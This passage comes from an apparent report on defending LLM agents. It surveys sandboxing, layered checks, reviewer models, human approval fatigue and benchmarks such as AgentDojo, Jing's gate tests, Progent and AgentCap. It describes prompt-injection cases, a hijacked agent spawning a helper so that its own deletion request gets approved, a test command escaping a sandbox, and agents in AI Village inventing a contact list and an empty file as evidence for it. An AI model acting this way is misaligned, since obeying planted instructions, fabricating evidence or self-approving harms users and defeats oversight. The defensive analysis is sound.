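L3M's split suits tasks that require sharing almost nothing with the outside world. Booking a flight isn't such a task, because the airline needs the passenger's name and travel dates. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for tasks like this, called AgentSandbox, in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. Its persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile, such as contact details, card numbers and preferences, and does not deal with outside services directly. For each task, it creates an ephemeral agent to contact them, and the system discards that agent when the task ends.

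The data minimiser sits between the two agents and decides which parts of the profile the ephemeral agent receives. If the user asks for a trip to Paris, a compromised hotel service might reply by asking for the user's social security number. The ephemeral agent can't reveal the number because it never received it. The I/O firewall applies fixed rules to everything that passes between the ephemeral agent and outside services, and a response filter checks the results before the persistent agent reads them.

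The researchers tested the framework on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and a set of prompt injection attacks, using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024:

| Type of task | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentSandbox | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 49.31% | 5.56% | 87.50% | 87.50% |
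| Slack | 74.29% | 3.81% | 95.24% | 90.48% |
| Travel | 27.14% | 7.14% | 75.00% | 80.00% |
| Workspace | 26.67% | 0.83% | 77.50% | 70.00% |
| Average | 44.35% | 4.34% | 83.81% | 82.00% |

The paper's text gives the undefended success rate as 58.84 per cent, which seems to be a mistake, since that is the average of a different column (tasks completed under attack). The improvement is large with either figure, and the defence reduced task completion only slightly on average, although completion of banking tasks under attack fell from 78.47 to 67.36 per cent. The comparison used one style of attack, a planted "important message", which did not adapt to the defence. It also tested all the components together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the minimiser.

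The minimiser can be wrong about what to withhold, because it relies on a language model's judgement. Its rules are stored as prompts for the model, and a policy engine adjusts them by rewarding task success and privacy. Even a perfect minimiser has to release whatever the task needs. If the hotel requires a card number to hold a room, the ephemeral agent must have one, and a compromised hotel service will get it. The user could limit the loss with a single-use card number that has a low spending limit.

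The shop can do much of this for its support agent without a model. The gateway knows which customer opened the ticket, so it can return only that customer's orders, leave out the payment details, and address the reply to the email on the account. An attacker who hides instructions in a ticket would then get a reply about their own orders. If one agent handles many tickets in a single session, a hijacked agent could still put an earlier customer's details into the reply, so the shop should start a new agent for each ticket. Someone who has taken over a customer's email account would still get that customer's orders, as they would from a human support worker following the same rules.

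## Why separate layers can fail together

The shop now has a gateway, a runner, signed approvals and limits on what its agents can read. It can multiply the failure rates of these barriers to estimate their combined protection only if they fail for unrelated reasons. The earlier example, in which three barriers that each missed one attack in ten let through one in a thousand, relied on this assumption.

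### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Let p be the share of attacks that each layer misses and n the number of layers. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past every layer is

pⁿ = 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that 2 per cent of attacks exploit something the layers have in common, such as an administrator's account, and defeat all of them at once. Call this share c. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, so it must miss a smaller share, q, of the remaining attacks:

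c + (1 − c)q = p, so q = (0.10 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.0816

If the layers are independent for those remaining attacks, the share that gets past all of them is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ = 0.0205, or about 2.05 per cent

That is about twenty times the original estimate, and adding layers barely reduces it:

| Layers | Attacks that get through if misses are independent | Attacks that get through with a 2 per cent shared cause |
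|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Halving the shared cause to 1 per cent would lower the three-layer figure to 1.07 per cent, whereas adding layers with the same weakness could never bring it below 2 per cent. The 2 per cent is a share of today's attacks, and it will rise if an attacker discovers the shared weakness, because that attacker will use it every time.

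Testing the layers one at a time can't reveal the problem, because each misses 10 per cent of attacks whether or not the layers fail independently. The shop has to run the same attacks against all the layers and count how often they fail together. In 1,000 test attacks, it should expect one joint failure if the layers are independent and about 21 if they are not. Such testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

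### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It examined N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

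Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

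Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

About half the faults involved more than one program. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of those cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed. The faults coincided because the programmers had found the same part of the problem difficult, not because they had copied each other.

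Running several versions of a program still helped. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million tests, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times, making the system roughly 17 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once, an improvement of several hundred times.

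The reply was to criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and three of his former students. They blamed the result on what Avizienis called a "casual programming process", and pointed to the small problem, the short acceptance test and the lack of strict development rules. They said their own experiments had used better methods and produced different results.

Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted theirs counted identical faults but did not test whether programs failed on the same inputs, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson also noted that their participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

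Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991), a later NASA-led study, also rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors. Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works, and they warned that their numbers might not apply to other programs.

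N-version programming was rare for decades because of its cost. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with the technique again. If one model writes all the versions, they may be more alike than the 27 students' versions were.

### One account behind every layer

The shop's agent, gateway and runner do different jobs, so they are less alike than 27 versions of one program. They can still depend on the same account, file or library:

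| Shared cause | How the layers fail together | How to separate them | What may remain shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator account or build pipeline | It installs altered versions of the agent, gateway and runner | Give each component its own owners and pipeline | The service that hosts the code |
| One cloud account or secret store | Its owner can take every component's keys or replace its machine | Use separate accounts, and keep approval keys outside all of them | The cloud provider |
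| A policy file the agent can edit | The agent permits its own request, and the runner receives a valid approval | Store the file where no agent can write | Whoever administers that storage |
| A common software library | One flaw lets an attacker into every component that loads it | Use few libraries in the checking code | The operating system |

Both of the year's big incidents are examples of the failures in this table. In the LiteLLM incident, the attacker used one owner's token to switch off the review rule and publish a release. In the OpenAI incident, the sandbox and the network rules relied on the same package service.

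A measurement of divided authority can miss shared causes of failure. Chen and colleagues hold a system's configuration fixed while they count the parties that must take part in each action. This is reasonable for comparing configurations, but it leaves out anyone who can change them. A configuration may require three parties for nearly every action and still let one administrator reduce that number to one.

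One layer can also depend on another for protection. Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, its rules or its log, because the sandbox keeps them out of reach. If the sandbox fails, the agent can rewrite the rules, and the gate fails too. Something close to this happened during Jing's tests. With the sandbox off for comparison, two test attacks reached the live system through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. A monitor detected this, and Jing restored the file.

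A misunderstanding between teams can be enough to make layers fail together. *The Security Jawbreaker* (Vachon, 2023) describes two services that each expect the other to check authority, so neither does. If the shop's gateway team assumes the runner verifies signatures, and the runner team assumes the gateway has already done so, a forged approval will get through. Vachon recommends that every service check each request itself, as close as possible to the data it protects.

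### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Companies often add a second language model to review the actions an agent proposes. How much this helps depends on whether the second model catches the agent's errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers' model families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 questions all nine were wrong, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

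effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would give about 2.6 effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1 per cent of questions, or about one in eleven.

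People disagree on many of these questions, and none concerned security, so the exact figures won't carry over to the shop's gateway. But the pattern appears elsewhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of automated judge.

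When a reviewer makes the same error as the agent, it raises no alarm. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposes some of these shared errors by pairing each claim with its logical opposite. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The paper also found that reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers produced errors that were at least as correlated.

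Reading the same input can matter as much as sharing training in making layers fail together. Suppose the server log contains a false entry showing that the engineer has already approved a deletion. If the agent and its reviewer both read the log, it can mislead both, even if different companies built the models.

Reid and colleagues describe a failure that involved no attacker. In mid-2025, four agents running on models from several companies were organising an event in a public experiment called AI Village. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using different models did not help, because all four agents trusted the same shared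 folder.

Anthropic tried to avoid this in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a reviewer model replaces most of the user's approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address. The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it does see that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, and it should block the action.

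This separates what the two models read, though the models may be identical. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the agent could run on that model or one other. Without the withheld text, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a real search or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it received that text.

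The reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The agents had made much the same mistake when they proposed these actions. This is consistent with a shared error, although 52 cases from one company can't establish the cause.

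### Agents that approve for one another

Suppose the shop requires a reviewer agent to approve every deletion. The deployment agent, hijacked by a line in a log, starts a helper and tells it that the engineer wants the old servers removed. The helper sends the request to the reviewer and repeats the claim. The reviewer sees a request from a different agent with a good reason, and approves it. Three agents appear in the log, but everything the reviewer relied on came from the deployment agent, so the review was not an independent check.

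The industry warning mentioned earlier, from the vendor Kovrr, was about this kind of self-approval. A person can do something similar by persuading a colleague to sign, but can't create a new colleague to do it. Self-approval differs from replication, where an added agent can act alone, because the required second approval does take place but is worthless.

Anthropic found that helpers are easy to mislead because they receive the main agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so whatever the main agent asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual words. It also reviews the helper's actions at the end, in case something the helper read has hijacked it.

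Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent in a chain less authority than the one before, and checking every sensitive action against the wishes of the person who started the work. Neither measure depends on an agent's account of what that person said. For the shop, the approval service should get the request from the gateway and the engineer's consent from the engineer's own signature. Another agent's approval can still catch mistakes, but that agent should not count as a separate party if the requesting agent can start it, write its instructions or choose what it reads.

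### People who approve almost everything

Human reviewers often don't read closely enough to catch much, even though they haven't had a model's training and so might notice what it misses. In its March post, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the rate had risen to the 97 per cent mentioned earlier.

Anthropic also tested how often people refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

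The two sets of results show that a tired person adds little to a model's review. The reviewer missed 116 commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, but they caught six. Requiring both approvals would therefore have left 110 missed commands. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, people would have to catch far more of the commands the reviewer misses for their routine approval to be a strong second layer.

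Knowing the risks does not seem to make developers check an agent's actions more closely before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often. The reason is unclear from the survey, but people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

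Some approval prompts give even a careful user little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run actions without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, as when it showed only a command to run a setup script that could do anything.

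People do better with fewer and clearer questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day. The study took about 11 minutes on average. Participants who approved or blocked each of 18 actions, described in plain language, blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the task. Some of these were mild, such as adding travel insurance for $12, so the figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

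Yan also tested having people set rules in advance, and they did worse, blocking about 40 per cent. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less careful.

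*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. A reviewer can read five requests carefully but is likely to approve the three-hundredth without reading it. An attacker can exploit this by sending many harmless requests before the dangerous one. The shop should let fixed rules decide routine changes and have its engineers review only deletions, payments and changes to the rules. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests each reviewer handles and secretly adding known bad ones to measure how many the reviewer catches. Without such a test, the shop has no measured failure rate for its human layer to use in any calculation.

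### Whoever sets up the system

Before authority can be divided, somebody has to create the accounts, install the gateway and write its first rules. That person starts with all the authority and could keep some of it by leaving behind a hidden account. The shop can make this power temporary and require two people to regain it.

A useful first step is to require two engineers to sign each new version of the policy rules with separate keys, and to have both the gateway and the runner reject any version that lacks either signature. Enforcing this with a setting in the code repository would be weaker, because the repository's owner could turn it off, as LiteLLM's attacker did. The requirement must also cover the software that checks the signatures and the list of accepted keys, or one person could replace those.

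Requiring two engineers to sign each change stops someone with a single stolen laptop, or a single dishonest engineer, from changing the rules. It doesn't help if two engineers collude, or if one signs whatever a colleague sends. It also can't restrict the cloud provider, which controls the machines.

The cloud account's owner can usually override all these arrangements, and the shop can't abolish that role because it may need it after a disaster. It can keep the recovery key offline and split it into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it. An attacker on the network can't reach the key, a thief needs two parts, and the shop can still rebuild the key if it loses one. The protection ends when the holders use the key, because malware on the computer they use could copy it. Recovery also takes longer, as LiteLLM found when it had to wake the people who could withdraw its container images.

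Slow recovery tempts companies to build a switch that turns off all checks in an emergency. Vachon warns that such a switch becomes an easy target and advises planning for shutdowns, restarts and failures when designing the system. The shop could instead prepare a few narrow emergency actions, such as restoring yesterday's configuration, and require two people for anything broader.

Neither measure removes an account that the installer hid on the first day. A second engineer can look for one by rebuilding the system from reviewed files and comparing the accounts and keys on the old and new versions. The comparison should reveal a forgotten or carelessly hidden login, but not a flaw that the installer wrote into the reviewed files and the second engineer missed.

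### More layers and more code

Every layer also adds software that an attacker can target. Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can make a system less reliable by adding components that can fail. Whether the added risk outweighs the benefit depends on what the new layer can do on its own.

A checker that can only refuse requests, and has no credentials or privileged access to its machine, is of little use to an attacker. If it fails open, the shop is roughly as well protected as it was before adding the checker, provided nobody has relaxed the other checks since. If it fails closed, work stops. A layer with its own powers is more dangerous. Codex's model reviewer could achieve 134 outcomes alone, and attackers got into LiteLLM through the security scanner it used. Before adding a layer, the shop should list the smallest groups again and check whether the new component appears as a group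 of one.

A small checker is easier to test, but it can still have defects. Jing's whole system had 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, yet it contained the four defects that no design review had found. Knight and Leveson's programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and different programmers still made the same mistakes. A small checker can also enforce only what its rules can express, so it can't judge whether a permitted connection limit is sensible.

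For the shop, a short program that compares a hash, verifies a signature and checks a number against a range is probably a better next layer than another model reviewer. It can have bugs, but planting a false note of the engineer's agreement in a server log can't change its result. Vachon accepts that checks at every step make a system harder to operate and may be unnecessary for many companies. A small shop might reasonably use these checks for its database and payments and keep a simple login for its test servers.

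## What dividing authority achieved and cost in tests

The shop has to test its gate and sandbox to learn how many attacks they would stop and how much ordinary work they would block. Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, which found the approval defects and lost log entries described earlier, measured both by adding protections one at a time and counting what still got through.

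Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate then returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" means a person must approve the action. An executor (the runner) checks the approval again and carries out the action. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The planner can send the gate a shell command or a structured intent, which is a typed request that names one operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths.

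The attacker in these tests fully controls the agent. It can disguise commands, edit a file after approval and reuse old approvals, but it can't change the gate, the policy or the log. Jing wrote 313 cases and froze them before testing any version of the system:

| Group | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Edit a file in the agent's workspace |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Delete a protected file |
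| Bypass attempts | 122 | Write a forbidden path in an unusual form |
| Tampering with files or approvals | 31 | Change a script after approval |
| Broken components | 32 | Run with the policy file missing |

### Telling the model to ask first

The simplest alternative to dividing authority is to give the model an instruction. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of the bypass attempts. Even at temperature 0, which should make answers most repeatable, they gave the same answer in all five runs in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases.

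Jing's main results count "ask" as permission, because a hijacked agent working unattended would approve its own request. This makes the first two figures easy to misread, since a model that followed its instruction to stop and ask is counted as having permitted the action. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on both kinds of attack, although it answered "ask" in about a third of all its calls. The rates therefore describe a system in which nobody independent answers the request, and they are too pessimistic for one in which an attentive engineer does.

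The same rule makes the models look better on ordinary work. DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation in 62.7 per cent of its calls on legitimate tasks. Jing counts those tasks as done, although an engineer who had to answer all those requests might not.

### From 98 per cent to 8

Jing built eight variants of the system. The main comparison uses 117 of the 122 bypass attempts, because the other five contained disguised commands that Windows would not have run anyway.

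| Variant | Attacks that got through | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches text in commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full architecture with a check of file contents just before execution | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The other three variants don't fit this comparison. One accepts only structured intents, for example, so only 18 of the attacks apply to it.

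Only the last two steps in the table isolate a single mechanism. Between the text-matching gate and the full architecture, Jing changed several things at once, including the kinds of request the system accepts, its logging and its response to broken components. The improvement from 43.6 to 30.8 per cent could have come from any of them. Checking file contents made no difference here because these attackers did not alter anything after approval, though it helped considerably against attackers who did. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36 attacks.

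The sandbox could do this because it applies its limits when a program tries to change a file, after the operating system has worked out which file the path means. The gate filters text, so it can miss a path written in another form. For example, Windows can keep a short alias for a folder, so `C:\PROGRA~1` may lead to the same place as `C:\Program Files`, and a rule that looks for the long name will miss the short one. A second text filter could easily have missed the same disguised paths.

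Jing's complete system still wrongly allowed 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations (23.0 per cent), although this count may include some "ask" answers that a person would have refused.

### A simulated sandbox and a real one

The 7.7 per cent comes partly from a simulation that predicted what the sandbox would block. Jing later ran 94 of the bypass commands against the real sandbox. Sixty-six of those runs gave evidence about the sandbox, and in five of them the command had an effect, a rate of 7.6 per cent.

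The close match is a coincidence. For the same 66 commands, the simulation gave 3.0 per cent. Across all 94, it predicted that five commands would have an effect, but five different commands did.

Of the five cases, three deleted files inside the workspace, and leftover files from the agent contaminated the result of a fourth. The fifth was a real escape. The sandbox blocked all writes outside the workspace but blocked deletions only on the workspace's own drive, so a command silently deleted a decoy file on another drive. The simulation had treated any place protected from writing as protected from deletion too.

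Running the same commands with the real sandbox on and off gives better evidence. In 88 valid pairs, 45 commands that the sandbox had refused went through when it was off, and no command went through only when it was on. The sandbox clearly helps, even though the simulation was wrong about which attacks would get past it.

### Refused work and added delay

The complete system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1 per cent). Jing first counted 11 refusals, but the simulation had wrongly treated five read-only tasks as writes. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 per cent.

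The gate had approved all 54. Its rules allowed writing to the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only to the session's working directory, so some tasks were approved and then failed. A company can fix this by changing either list to match the other. Opening the temporary folder in the sandbox would let more work finish, but a hijacked agent could write there too. Removing the folder from the gate's list would still block the work, but the agent would find out before the job started.

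Jing compares this with the models that had only an instruction, among which Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out 1 of 30 normal tasks but permitted 53 of 59 bypass attempts. The model tests used a smaller sample of cases, so they support the direction of the trade-off but not its exact size.

The gate added only about 4 to 6 milliseconds of delay with an empty log. In a 24-hour run, the delay grew by about 50 milliseconds for every 10,000 log entries, and reading the log backwards halved that. Jing then found that the test program was itself reading the whole log, and fixing this cut the increase to 4.6 milliseconds. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries in a month or two. The gate uses no language model, whereas asking the three models for a decision cost $0.22 on average.

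Debnath's InfoQ article proposes service targets for a gateway and runner. They are goals, with no measurements behind them, and Debnath suggests pausing automation when a system misses them. Jing's results can be set beside two of the five:

| Measure | Debnath's target | Jing's nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a policy decision | Under 100 milliseconds | 4 to 6 milliseconds with an empty log, but 228 to find the oldest of 50,000 entries |
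| Denied actions | At most 2 per cent | Of 54 normal tasks, the gate denied none and the sandbox blocked six |
| Time to start a runner | Under 2 seconds in development, 5 in staging | Not measured |
| Time to delete the runner's environment | Under 30 seconds | Not measured |
| Time until staff can search the log | Under 5 minutes | Not measured |

If the shop counted denials only at its gateway, it would report zero for the tasks in the second row and comfortably meet the target, even though one task in nine failed at the runner.

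### How far Jing's results reach

Jing designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran the tests alone, on one Windows 11 machine. Most of the results record whether the system permitted an action, and Jing infers the damage from that. The tests leave out agents that work together and attacks on the software supply chain, so they don't show how the system would handle a case like LiteLLM's. They also don't cover what happens when a blocked agent asks a person for wider access and the person agrees. The comparisons between variants are the strongest evidence, because they use the same attacks and change known parts of the system.

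### Working without a shell

Eisenach and colleagues measured a different drawback in L3M, Amazon's strict harness, by testing how much work an agent can still finish when it has only tools that need no review. A tool qualifies if the harness can undo its effects or if a token limits in advance what the tool can reach. The table adds detail to the Terminal-Bench scores given earlier, which come from three attempts at each of 37 tasks, all with Claude Opus 5.

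| Setup | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls per successful attempt | Minutes per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 30.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 28.1 |
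| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 21.6 |
| L3M without a shell or tools the agent wrote itself | 24.3% | 41.5 | 24.5 |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the agent achieves about two thirds as much with the restricted tools as with a shell, which is right for tasks solved at least once. But it had 18 successful attempts with the restricted tools and 34 with the shell, or roughly half as many, so it was also less reliable without a shell on the tasks it could solve. Letting the agent write its own tools raised the score by 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37.

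In the reviewed setups, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined every shell command. It could accept the command, or object and suggest a safer tool, and the agent could then defend its choice. About 90 per cent of the commands were eventually judged safe. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6 per cent of cases and withdrew the command in another 2 per cent. The two models still disagreed on 2.4 per cent, and a person would decide those cases.

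Sending one command in forty to a person is a big improvement on asking about every command. Review adds a median of 8.6 seconds per reviewed command and about 85 per cent more model calls per attempt. With 37 tasks, the differences in success between the reviewed and unreviewed setups are too small to mean anything. None of the tasks contained an attack, so the evaluation doesn't show what review catches.

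### Progent and AgentCap

Other researchers have tested narrower controls on which tool calls an agent may make. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a Slack summary of recent emails, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. If one of those emails says to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need another permission to do so.

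Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare each new policy with the old one. It applies narrower policies automatically but requires approval for broader ones. Only 6 per cent of updates in the tests needed approval. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions described earlier, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, a similar benchmark.

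In those tests the approver accepted every broader policy, to imitate a careless user. This made the test severe, but it also meant that the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the main result. The protection came from enforcing a policy that the policy-writing model had mostly kept sensible. Attacks aimed at that model raised the attack success rate only slightly. With a careful reviewer, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients, no attacks succeeded.

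Progent did worse in an outside test. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) ran Progent's released code on all 949 AgentDojo attacks, including those from two attack tasks that Shi and colleagues had excluded. These tasks try to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, and Shi and colleagues argued that a dishonest listing could do this without any prompt injection. Progent let through about as many attacks as AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own rival system, which let through 5.09 per cent. The two restored tasks may explain much of the increase from 1.0 per cent.

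The larger difference was in completed work:

| System, running on GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 68.04% | 59.64% |
| AgentCap | 78.35% | 74.88% |

Progent's policies often allowed only values the model had predicted, so legitimate calls with other values failed. AgentCap instead checks where a sensitive value came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient's account appears only in untrusted text, and allows it if the user supplied the account.

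This comparison somewhat favours AgentCap because its developers wrote a policy for each part of the benchmark after reading the tool descriptions and user tasks, while Progent had to generate its policies as it ran. A business whose agent does a few predictable jobs could also write its policies by hand, but this would not work for a general assistant. Each AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so a rule-based gateway should easily meet Debnath's 100-millisecond target if it avoids slow lookups.

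### MiniScope and unnecessary permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out the smallest set of account permissions that a task needs, using the permission groups that services such as Gmail already publish, and asks the user for any that are missing. It treats the choice as an optimisation problem that penalises broader permissions more heavily. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. If two sets tie, MiniScope's choice between them may be arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success.

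The method found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 operations but needed only 32. It could modify and delete email, although it was described in the product as read-only.

MiniScope made requests take 1 to 6 per cent longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18 and 60 per cent of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Once a user has granted a permission, MiniScope does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing it.

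### Which results can be compared

Jing's 7.7 per cent and Progent's 1.0 per cent are not directly comparable. Jing's tests start with a harmful action that the agent has already proposed, so almost every attack succeeds if nothing blocks it. AgentDojo's tests start with a planted instruction, which the model often ignores, and more than half the attacks fail without any defence. The same gate would score better on AgentDojo because it would receive fewer harmful requests.

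| Result | Fair comparison | Misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jing's 7.7% attack success | Jing's other variants on the same 117 attacks | Progent's 1.0%, which includes attacks that the model ignored |
| AgentCap's 5.09% attack success | Progent on the same 949 attacks with the same model | Jing's real-sandbox rate of 7.6% |
| L3M's 27.0% of tasks without a shell | L3M with a shell | Jing's 88.9% of normal tasks, which are mostly single operations |
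| MiniScope's confirmations for 18 to 60% of requests | Asking about each operation, in the same simulation | L3M's disputes over 2.4% of reviewed commands |

Even a fair comparison of attack success can miss a weakness in a defence. In an example from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to raise a user's rent payment, and a planted instruction tells it to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker. If the model ignores the instruction, the defence gets a perfect score, even if it would have let the redirected payment through.

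Ajar therefore offers the defence many calls that the task does not need, including ones the agent never proposed, and calculates

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls offered)

A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment to someone else a weight of 27. Suppose a defence faces nine harmless reads and one such payment, none of them needed. If it allows only the payment, its leakage is 27/36, or 0.75. If it allows only the reads, its leakage is 9/36, or 0.25. Ajar also reports the share of necessary calls that get through, because a defence that blocked everything would have a leakage of 0.

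Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode. Two had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks than the other. A company can't use the two numbers that developers usually publish to work out how much unnecessary access a defence leaves open.

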